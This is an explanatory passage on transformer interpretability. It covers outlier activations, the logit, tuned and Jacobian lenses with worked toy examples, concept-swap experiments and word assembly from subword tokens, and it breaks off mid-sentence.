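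Other experiments also suggest that optimisers that scale each weight separately contribute to outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found the same difference between Adam and SGD in a six-layer network that classifies images, so the effect isn't specific to transformers or language. Normalisation layers raised kurtosis under both optimisers. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined Muon, an optimiser that processes the update of a whole weight matrix at once, with a single-gain normalisation and an extra learned matrix at the embedding. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. This shows that the outliers are avoidable, but because three things changed together, it doesn't show how much Muon contributed. In *Advancing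 Model Refinement* (2026), which only fine-tuned existing models, Muon gave lower kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks.

The coordinates with the largest outliers, known as massive activations, depend partly on chance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first copy, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. A finding about coordinate 357 therefore applies to one training run. In the first copy, the largest coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The raw gradients were far too weak to maintain these coordinates against weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, but Adam's rescaling made the gradients strong enough.

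These outliers can also make a valid cosine misleading. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), the massive activations of GPT-2 lie in coordinates 447, 378 and 138, and such values reach about 3,000. Suppose that two residual vectors both have 3,000 in coordinate 447 and entries of 1 or −1 everywhere else. Even if the other 767 coordinates are unrelated, the cosine is about 0.9999. Rotation does not change this cosine, so it passes the test of Yao and colleagues, but it gives almost no information about the other coordinates. Checking whether a few coordinates dominate helps when interpreting such a number.

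A direction can also be special without lying along an axis. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) studied the direction corresponding to the model's prediction and found that the geometry of the residual stream was organised around it in every model tested. The unembedding defines this direction, so any rotation of the model rotates the direction too.

The ordinary coordinates seem to carry a little meaning of their own. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired Pythia-160M with other models and gave both models in each pair the same 627 sentences. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 for the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation.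 The difference is small, but the correlation was higher for the models' own axes in all 12 pairs. This result doesn't conflict with those on random seeds, because the matching ignores how the coordinates are numbered. The models' own axes also predicted human brain responses to the sentences slightly better than rotated ones did, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. Rotations optimised for the purpose did better than the models' own axes, so a single residual coordinate is usually a poor unit of explanation, even if it isn't quite arbitrary.

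## Reading a hidden state as words

A transformer's unembedding matrix turns the final residual vector into a score for each token. In 2020 the writer nostalgebraist applied it to residual vectors from earlier layers and called this the logit lens. Two later methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, first multiply the vector by another matrix. They get that matrix in different ways, so they often return different words for the same vector.

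### The logit lens, step by step

To apply the logit lens at layer $\ell$:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the residual vector $h_\ell$ at one position, before any normalisation.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it, taking the mean and the divisor from $h_\ell$ itself.
3. Multiply the result by $W_U$, which gives one logit per vocabulary token.
4. Sort the tokens by logit, or apply the softmax to get probabilities.

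In one line,

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Some accounts leave out step 2. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the lens as $W_U h_\ell$, which omits the learned gain. This formula scores each token with the stored row $w_t$ instead of $u_t$, the vector the model uses, so the ranking of the tokens can change.

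The divisor matters less. In a model with RMSNorm, it divides every token's score by the same number, so it changes how confident the readout looks but not which token ranks first. LayerNorm also adds a bias, which gives each token a fixed score that the divisor doesn't affect. Suppose two tokens score 10 and 8 before the division and have fixed scores of 0 and 1. With a divisor of 1, their logits are 10 and 9, but with a divisor of 4, they are 2.5 and 3, so the second token ranks higher.

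The three-token model from the previous section has no normalisation, so the lens is $W_U h$. The embedding of A is (1, 0), and the unembedding rows of A, B and C are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1). The logits are therefore (0, 1, −1), and the top token is B, with a probability of about 0.67. The token at this position is A, but the lens gives what the model would predict as the next token if no later layer added anything. Comparing the vector with the columns of $W_E$ instead would show which token is present.

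This distinction is easy to miss in a model with tied weights, such as GPT-2. If we ignore normalisation, the input token's score is the dot product of its embedding with itself. This tends to be large, so the lens often returns the input token at the first layer.

### When later layers move a concept

The logit lens works only if a direction has the same meaning at layer $\ell$ as at the final layer. All layers share one residual stream, so a function-preserving change of coordinates does not affect the lens's scores. The readout can still be wrong because a later layer may move a concept from one direction to another.

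Suppose the toy model has a later layer that adds $(b-a,\ a-b)$ to every vector $(a, b)$. This layer only adds to the stream, as all layers do, but the sum is $(b, a)$, so it swaps the two coordinates. The vector (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the model predicts A, but the logit lens applied before the swap gives B.

How often this happens depends on the model and the depth. *J-Space* (2026) tries the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. At the lower layers the paper inspects, the logit lens gives "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. By contrast, the logit lens gives the right word everywhere in Huginn-0125, though weakly, for the example prompt in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). Huginn-0125 is a looped model, which runs some of its layers repeatedly.

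In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues studied the problem systematically. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), they found that the covariance of the residual vectors (which coordinates vary, and which vary together) differs more between layers that are further apart. They also found that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

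Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ while leaving the model unchanged. It minimises the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction at layer $\ell$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from the other. The tuned lens is therefore trained to predict the final output from an earlier layer. It does this much better than the logit lens, and was the standard correction to it for a few years.

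However, the tuned lens can forecast the model's output well without revealing what the vector contains. For example, it can learn to output the most likely colour as soon as the vector encodes that the answer to a question will be a colour, even if the model has not yet identified the object the question is about.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) replaces the trained map with one computed from the model's derivatives. The paper comes from Anthropic, and most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

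If we change one coordinate of $h_\ell$ at position $t$ a little, the final residual vectors at that position and all later ones change too. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, with one row per final coordinate and one column per coordinate of $h_\ell$. The lens uses its average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

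The average runs over the position $t$ of the change, every position $t'$ from there to the end of the text, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. This gives one $d \times d$ matrix per layer. Computing these matrices takes one backward pass per residual coordinate for each prompt. After that, each readout takes one extra matrix multiplication.

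Averaging over prompts separates what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output from how the model uses it in one text. Including later positions lets a word score highly because the model may use it several tokens later, even if it isn't the likely next token.

The logit lens is the special case $J_\ell = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. At the final layer, the formula gives almost exactly that. A final vector affects itself and no other final vector, so of the 8,256 pairs of positions in a 128-token text, only the 128 that pair a position with itself contribute. The average is the identity divided by 64.5, and the normalisation removes this factor. (The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 actually stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts.)

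The matrix $J_\ell$ carries an activation $h_\ell$ forward to the final layer as $J_\ell h_\ell$. Its transpose carries token $t$'s reading direction $u_t$ back to layer $\ell$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* writes the result as $v_t = J_\ell^T u_t$. Gurnee and colleagues call the rows of $W_U J_\ell$ "J-lens vectors", which match the $v_t$ only if $W_U$ already includes the gain. For RMSNorm, the lens logit is then $v_t^T h_\ell$ divided by a number that is the same for every token $t$, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains.

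A small example shows how the three lenses can give different results. Suppose the toy model has one neuron after the layer we are reading. For a vector $(a, b)$, the neuron's activation is $\max(0,\ a - 1.5)$, and it adds (0, 6) times this activation to the vector. The only states that occur at the layer we are reading are (1, 0) and (2, 0).

| State | Final vector | Model predicts | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
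|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | B | B | B | A |
| (2, 0) | (2, 3) | A | B | A | A |

The logit lens skips the neuron and gives B for both states. A tuned lens can learn the map $(a,\ b + 3a - 3)$, which is correct for both. The Jacobian lens averages the Jacobians at the two states. At (1, 0) the neuron is off, so a small change passes through unchanged. At (2, 0) it is on, and raising $a$ by 1 raises the second coordinate by 6. The average gives the map $(a,\ b + 3a)$, which turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), so A gets a score of 3 and B a score of 1. This is the wrong prediction for the first state, but the map correctly shows that increasing $a$ favours A on average over the two states.

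The example also shows that the method is approximate. A derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies the Jacobian by the whole vector and leaves out the constant term (the −3 that the tuned lens learned). *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses this bias, describes the readout as an average over the outputs the model is heading towards, and proposes a filtered Jacobian lens. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that keeping only the top 20% improved the recovery of intermediate concepts on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B.

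*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) identifies which directions the average favours. It calls them coherent features, and their effects grow through the layers and point the same way in different contexts. If a direction raises a token's logit by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it. A direction that adds 1 in every context shows up clearly, although its effect in any single context is smaller.

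### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts for which the model must work out a concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the next token. One prompt asks about a planet's colour, and the model has to identify the planet as Mars and then get to "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 (the paper numbers layers as percentages of depth) it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

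The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate concept highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and associations, and large on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts. In both of these sets, the position being read was a punctuation mark or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept.

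Removing each lens's vector for the intermediate concept tests whether the model uses these directions. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. But the tuned lens agreed most with the model's actual next-token prediction at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens agreed least.

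These tests support the claim that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output. But all six sets score a lens on finding a hidden intermediate step, so they don't show that the tuned lens is worse for every purpose. Someone studying early exit from a model, for example, would want a forecast of the output. The inventors of the Jacobian lens ran the comparison, though they say that the logit lens captures much of the same content in the later layers and is very useful in practice.

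The tuned lens had a more serious problem in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Its matrix $A_\ell$ was almost the identity there, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. At those depths, the lens was predicting common tokens without using the activation it was supposed to interpret.

| Lens | Map before the final normalisation | Where the map comes from | What the top token estimates |
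|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $h_\ell$ | nothing to fit | the prediction if later layers added nothing |
| Tuned | $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ | training to match the final prediction | the final prediction |
| Jacobian | $J_\ell h_\ell$ | average derivatives over 1,000 prompts | what the vector tends to make the model say, now or later |

None of the lenses gave meaningful readouts in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The researchers do not know whether these layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold something the lenses fail to read. The Jacobian lens is most informative from about 38% to 92% of the depth. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the next token.

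### The J-space is not a subspace

Each layer has one lens vector for every vocabulary token, so there are far more lens vectors than residual dimensions. They typically span the entire residual stream. If "J-space" meant their span, it would contain every activation and the term would be useless.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the combinations. The J-space at layer $\ell$ is the set of points

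$$\sum_t c_t v_t, \qquad c_t \ge 0, \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } c_t \text{ nonzero},$$

where $k$ is usually no more than 25. The number comes from a measurement. In the middle layers, adding lens vectors to a reconstruction of the activation improves it more than adding random directions does, but only up to a median of about 25 vectors.

In the toy model with $J_\ell = I$, the lens vectors are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1). With $k = 1$, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but neither their sum (1, 1) nor (−1, 0), so it isn't a subspace. With $k = 2$, it is the whole plane. In a real model the dimension is in the thousands, so a limit of $k = 25$ leaves most points out, but which points are inside still depends on $k$.

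A vector splits into the nearest point in the J-space and the remainder, called the non-J-space part. With $k = 1$, the vector (3, 1) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 1). The second piece points along the lens vector of A. "Outside the J-space" thus means "left over after using $k$ lens vectors", and the leftover can still score highly for some token. Rotating the residual stream preserves the split, but stretching an axis would change it, because "nearest" depends on how one measures distance. The $v_t$ start out as reading directions, and building activations from them treats them as writing directions. Barez and colleagues use "J-space" differently, for the range of layers where the lens works best.

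### Swapping a concept

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and then name it in one word. When the model was about to answer "Soccer", they swapped the lens vectors of "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position, and it answered "Rugby".

The swap works on two coordinates. Let $V$ be the matrix with the two lens vectors as columns and $V^\dagger$ its pseudoinverse, which is needed because the vectors aren't perpendicular. Then $c = V^\dagger h$ gives the amounts of the two vectors in $h$, and the new activation is

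$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers. Everything perpendicular to both lens vectors stays the same.

This shows that lens vectors can change the answer, but not whether another representation of rugby would work just as well. So the researchers built a concept vector without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model responds to "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector using $k = 16$ and repeated the swap with each part. They counted a swap as successful if the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

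| What the swap used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. When the researchers also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, the remainder's effect fell from 5% to zero, which suggests that even this small effect passed through those coordinates.

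The result is a strong reason not to treat the largest part of a vector as the most important one. But the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the success rates compare the effects of equal lengths, not what the two parts contribute when the model runs normally. Without rescaling, the remainder is almost four times as long as the part with 6.5% of the variance. Some advantage was also to be expected, since the method selects lens vectors for their average effect on the output.

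A second experiment used questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For a test on 90 prompts, the researchers built directions for the intermediate concepts from average activations and split them in the same way. Swapping the J-space part put the new answer in first place in 61% of cases, about as often as swapping the lens vectors themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, or 6% with the lens coordinates held fixed. The J-space part was still far more effective, but the gap was much smaller than the earlier 59 against 5.

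### Replications and doubts

Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens, and the website Neuronpedia offers fitted lenses for dozens of open models, so outsiders can check the readouts. *J-Space* applied the Jacobian lens to the spider prompt in Gemma-3-4b and found "spiders" at layer 21, then as the top word at layers 22 to 24, several layers before anything relevant appeared in the logit lens.

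*JLence*, a small reimplementation on GitHub that has not been peer reviewed, covers Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One of its prompts asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42, six layers before the logit lens did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens placed it below 50,000th even in the middle of the network. But on the smallest model, the logit lens matched the model's prediction in the middle layers at least as often as the Jacobian lens did.

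By its own count, *JLence* reproduced five of the paper's six main findings, all except selectivity. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Sonnet 4.5, the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one but still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish. In the smaller models *JLence* tested, the same swap also turned the continuation into French. Removing an approximation of the J-space from Gemma-2-9b lowered scores on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for a random subspace of the same size. *JLence* suggests the effect may need larger models, but its cruder method of finding the J-space could also explain the difference. It isn't clear which explanation is right until someone runs the original procedure on large open models. *JLence* did not repeat the experiment that produced the 88%, 59% and 5% results.

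*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* tests whether a model accepts an answer that someone supplies, which is a different task from naming a concept. In Llama and Qwen models, swapping the components reconstructed from the lens did not change how often the model accepted the answer, while swapping the remaining components reduced it. This does not contradict the Anthropic experiment, but it suggests that the J-space part does not matter for every behaviour.

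The choice of words to look for can matter as much as the choice of lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used Jacobian lens readouts to predict whether a model would emit a certain marker. Anthropic's readout had a median AUC of 0.531 on four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A readout from the same lens that used longer word lists reached 0.717, but it was also near chance on one of the four.

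Concepts without a one-token name are also hard to read. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", where a reader might see only "photo". Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts at some positions make no sense to them, and that they don't know why.

### Does the architecture justify any lens?

A common argument for these methods relies on the residual stream being a sum. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that the stream is a linear combination of the outputs of all earlier components, and that this enables methods like the logit lens. John Hewitt, a computer scientist, rejects this argument in a note called *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asking what the stream is supposed to be linear in.

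The final vector is a sum of layer outputs, each with weight 1, so it is linear in those outputs. But adding a vector $v$ at layer $q$ changes the input to every later layer, which can change their outputs too, so the change in the final vector is generally not $v$ or any simple function of $v$. In the toy model with one neuron, adding (1, 0) to the state (1, 0) changes the final vector by (1, 3), while subtracting (1, 0) changes it by (−1, 0).

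Hewitt adds that writing a state as a sum of layer outputs doesn't require residual connections. In a network without them, each state is still a weighted sum of layer outputs, with weight 1 for the latest layer and 0 for the others. If that kind of linearity justified the logit lens, it would justify it for every neural network. He concludes that there is no inherent reason to think a middle layer's readout shows what the model is about to output, and that we need experiments before trusting a lens.

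The central argument holds for every transformer with nonlinear layers, but one of its details depends on where the model normalises. Hewitt writes an MLP as $\mathrm{Norm}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x))$, with the normalisation applied to the output. On this basis he says that an MLP's contribution to the stream isn't even linear in its neurons' activations. GPT-2 normalises the input instead:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{in}\,\mathrm{norm}(x)),$$

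leaving out the biases. Here, doubling one neuron's activation exactly doubles what that neuron adds to the stream. In a model that normalises the output, the divisor depends on all the neurons together, so this no longer holds. The same applies to attention heads and their mixed value vectors. The difference is important when splitting a logit by component, but it does not rescue the logit lens, because in both designs the MLP's output is nonlinear in $x$.

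Residual connections still make the logit lens more plausible than it would be without them. Within one position, the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the end is a product of terms

$$(I + D_n)\cdots(I + D_2)(I + D_1),$$

where each $D$ is the derivative of one later component. The logit lens keeps only the $I$ in each bracket. In a network without residual connections the product would be $D_n \cdots D_1$, and there would be no reason to expect anything close to the identity. How good the approximation is depends on training, as Hewitt would agree, since he thinks residual connections probably make it easier to learn functions for which additive changes work.

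In Sonnet 4.5, the cosine similarity between the logit lens and Jacobian lens vectors for the same token was near zero in the first third of the network. It rose to around 0.7 by layer 58 and approached 1 in the last few layers. The logit lens treats later layers as the identity, which is therefore reasonable near the end of this model but badly wrong near the beginning.

Hewitt's objection also applies to the Jacobian lens. The lens replaces the assumption $J_\ell = I$ with a measured average, but it still applies a linear map where the model applies a nonlinear function. The evidence supporting it comes from swaps and removals, and covers only the models and tasks on which people have tried them.

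### Checks before trusting a readout

Several inexpensive checks catch most of the errors described above.

- Apply the lens code to the final residual vector and compare the result with the model's own logits. They should match almost exactly. *JLence* got a difference of 0.0 on all four models it tested, after handling details such as Gemma-2's limit on the size of logits. With the Jacobian replaced by the identity, the code should also reproduce the logit lens.

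- Make sure that the lens belongs to the model. *U-Space* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian is specific to one checkpoint. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that the available Gemma lens came from the base model, so its researchers fitted a new one for the instruction-tuned version, using 100 text sequences.

- Choose the layers and the words before looking. With dozens of layers, many positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, a suggestive word will turn up somewhere. *U-Space* fixed its readout layer at two-thirds of the depth for every model. *Silent Dissent* registered its range of layers in advance and counted how often a concept's tokens reached the top 100, minus the same count for an unrelated control concept.

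- Run the lens on unrelated prompts. If the same words appear there, they come from the lens or from the model's general habits. For a tuned lens, also look at the readout from $b_\ell$ alone.

- Compare the top words with the model's next-token prediction. If they match, the readout may show the coming output and not an intermediate step. Using both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens helps here, and a word that only the tuned lens gives is more likely to be a forecast.

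- Change the activation along the lens vector and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This needs a random direction of the same size for comparison, and a prompt that should not be affected. In *JLence*, swapping "France" for "China" in Gemma-2-9b changed the capital of France to Beijing as intended, but it also changed the capital of Germany to Beijing, with a probability of 0.72. The edit had moved something broader than France.

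- Don't treat a missing word as missing information. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them at about the right column, so it must be tracking the line's length. Yet no numbers appear in the Jacobian lens, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers doesn't move the line break. Asked how long a line is, the model answers correctly, and the numbers do appear.

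## What the residual stream at one position contains

The common name for the residual vector at position $i$, "the representation of token $i$", is accurate only before the first layer. In the prompt "She poured the milk into the", the vector at position 6 starts as the embedding of "the" plus a position vector. After the last layer, the unembedding maps the vector at that position to a prediction such as "cup" or "glass", so attention heads must have added information about the milk and the pouring.

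In between, the vector can hold any mixture of the current token's identity, its meaning in context, information from other positions and the coming prediction. The token's identity may not survive, because Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information. For example, some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they write the negative of what they read.

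The final vector at a position isn't enough to identify which vectors were added to produce it. In the three-token model with the text "A C", the final vector at position 2 is (1, 2), which is C's embedding, (1, 1), plus the (0, 1) that the head added from position 1. But (1, 2) is also A's embedding plus twice B's. Changing the text shows that part of the vector came from position 1, because with B at that position, the head writes nothing and the final vector at position 2 is (1, 1).

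Each kind of content needs its own test.

| Content | Test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| current token's identity | compare the vector with the columns of $W_E$, or train a classifier to name the token | with tied weights, a match may be a prediction; a classifier can find information that the model never uses |
| meaning in context | insert the vector into a new prompt and ask the model to repeat the word | the vector may fail as an input even if later layers can read it |
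| information from other positions | change an earlier token, keep the current one, and copy activations between the two runs | the copied activations may differ in other ways too |
| coming prediction | apply the unembedding and compare with the model's output | a later layer may move a concept to another direction |

### Do embeddings and unembeddings use separate subspaces?

If the current token and the coming prediction had separate subspaces, one could read each without interference from the other. Elhage and colleagues investigated this in 2021 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In wide models, the embeddings and the unembeddings were each concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. They then normalised both matrices, joined them into one set of vectors and applied PCA again. Both matrices used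 some of the resulting dimensions, and only one matrix used the others. The researchers suggest that these unshared dimensions put a kind of upper bound on how much the embedding and unembedding subspaces overlap.

This is evidence against both complete overlap and complete separation, but it doesn't establish two subspaces with a boundary between them. PCA ranks directions by variance, and a matrix can still use a direction along which its rows vary little. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found that the unembedding rows of Llama-2-70B span all 8,192 dimensions. The top 25% of principal components hold 50% of the variance, and the top 54% hold 80%.

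A dimension can be mixed even when a token has dissimilar vectors in the embedding and unembedding matrices. In the three-token model, both matrices use both axes, but A's embedding equals B's unembedding row. GPT-2 ties its weights, so every dimension is mixed regardless of what the layers do.

PCA of the weights also doesn't show what the layers write. In a LessWrong post, Guda reports from measurements of activations that the unembedding row of the predicted token lies about 84–87° from the directions in which residual vectors vary most between prompts. Most of that variation therefore doesn't contribute directly to the predicted token's logit. Such a large angle is not very surprising, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or two of 90°.

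Guda's intervention is more informative. At about 70% of the depth, Guda scrambled the leading directions of variation that remained after removing the predicted token's row. This changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. When Guda scrambled a random subspace instead, the text first differed at about token 23 on average. The vector therefore contains much that affects the output besides its component along the predicted token's row. Some of the effect may have come directly through the rows of competing tokens, which Guda did not remove.

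### How early layers assemble a word from its pieces

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, such as "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model can first combine all the pieces at the position of the last one, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the name for this process, detokenization, to 2022 work on how a model's first layers map split words to a meaning.

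Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested the idea in Llama-2-7B. They split words that are normally one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", then found the input embedding closest to the vector at the last piece. They used $W_E$ instead of the unembedding because they wanted to identify the current word, not the next one. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the whole word in more than 80% of cases. The rate then fell, possibly because the prediction of the next token was replacing the current word in the vector.

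Words without a token of their own have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice", replaced the word with a vector from one of the model's layers, and checked whether the model wrote the word out. This worked for 64% of words with vectors from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of words, no layer's vector worked. The model may have no single vector for those words, or it may have one that doesn't work as an input. The test moves a vector from a middle layer to the start of the network, so it succeeds only if the vector represents the word in both places.

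These tests show what one can decode from the last piece, but not how that information got there. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in the same model. Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece of a split word and the vector of the unsplit word. By this measure, the model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or".

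The last piece is the same in both words, so the difference at its position must come from the earlier piece. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter count from 0) from successful runs into failed ones closed 53% of the gap on average. The same operation closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", and 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

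For pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, and the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. So attention brings a signal about the earlier piece to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the piece already there. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in all twelve models they tested. The process took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary positions and 5 to 10 in those with learned position vectors.

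The two papers disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves the word from a stored lexicon, because the MLP's output usually promotes the word before the word appears in the residual stream. Busigin and Pinter rule out a discrete lookup because reconstruction changes smoothly when they scale the MLP's output. That doesn't seem decisive, since scaling a lookup's output could also have a smooth effect.

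A model can fail to assemble a word from its pieces. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of a new word. Their method needs an unsplit version of each word for comparison, so it can't show whether rare words and names, which are always split, are assembled the same way.

### Concept and token subspaces

The vector at the end of a word can hold both the word's meaning and its spelling. David Bau's group at Northeastern University separates the two using attention heads that copy one or the other.

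In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used prompts in which a sequence of random tokens is followed by a word split into several tokens, such as "w", "ax", "wing". The random tokens then appear again. In a second version of the prompt, they replaced everything in the first half, so there was no "waxwing" to copy. They took one head's output from the original prompt, at the position just before the word should reappear, and inserted it when running the model on the second version. If this raised the probability of "ax", which is two tokens ahead, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They call these concept heads. To find token heads, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token only.

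Concept heads attend mostly to the last piece of a word, which fits the evidence on assembly. Turning off 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b made the model paraphrase text it was supposed to copy, so "my comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines". Turning off concept heads made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms but not at copying verbatim.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, turned these heads into two matrices, the concept lens and the token lens. Each is a sum over the 80 highest-scoring heads of one kind:

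$$L_{\text{concept}} = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{concept heads}} W_{OV}^h, \qquad L_{\text{token}} = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{token heads}} W_{OV}^h.$$

Multiplying a residual vector by this sum keeps what these heads would copy from it and weakens the rest. However, the heads are in different layers and the model never applies them all to the same vector, so the main justification for adding them is that it works.

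To test the analogy between Athens and Greece and between Beijing and China, Feucht and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Run "She travelled to Athens" and the same phrase with the other three names, and save the vector at the last token from one chosen layer.
2. Multiply all four vectors by $L$.
3. Compute $L\,x_{\text{Athens}} - L\,x_{\text{Greece}} + L\,x_{\text{China}}$.
4. Check whether the nearest of all the words in the task is Beijing.

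For analogies of this kind, accuracy was 80% with the concept lens and 47% with the raw vectors. The token lens suits changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing". On the project's web page, Feucht and colleagues report accuracy of about 80% for these with the token lens and about 30% with the raw vectors. The vector holds a word's meaning in context. Without a phrase before the word, accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as money on its own.

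"Subspace" is a loose term here. Both matrices have full rank, so neither strictly projects onto a space smaller than the residual stream. Keeping only the 256 largest of 4,096 singular values preserved accuracy, so a much smaller space is enough for these tasks. But nothing shows that the concept and token spaces are disjoint. Pluralising a noun works in both, while forming the third person of a verb ("search" to "searches") works only with the token lens. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, the selected heads did no better than a sum of all the heads in the model.

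### Do multilingual models think in English?

Llama-2's training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, yet the model can translate between French and Chinese. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to test the common assumption that it translates into English internally. Their prompts gave four French words with Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. In other prompts, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly at every layer. They repeated the experiments with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

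In the middle layers, the lens gave "flower", and the Chinese word took over only near the end. Wendler and colleagues also measured how close the vectors came to the unembedding rows as a group. For a residual vector $h$ and rows $w_t$, the squared "token energy" is
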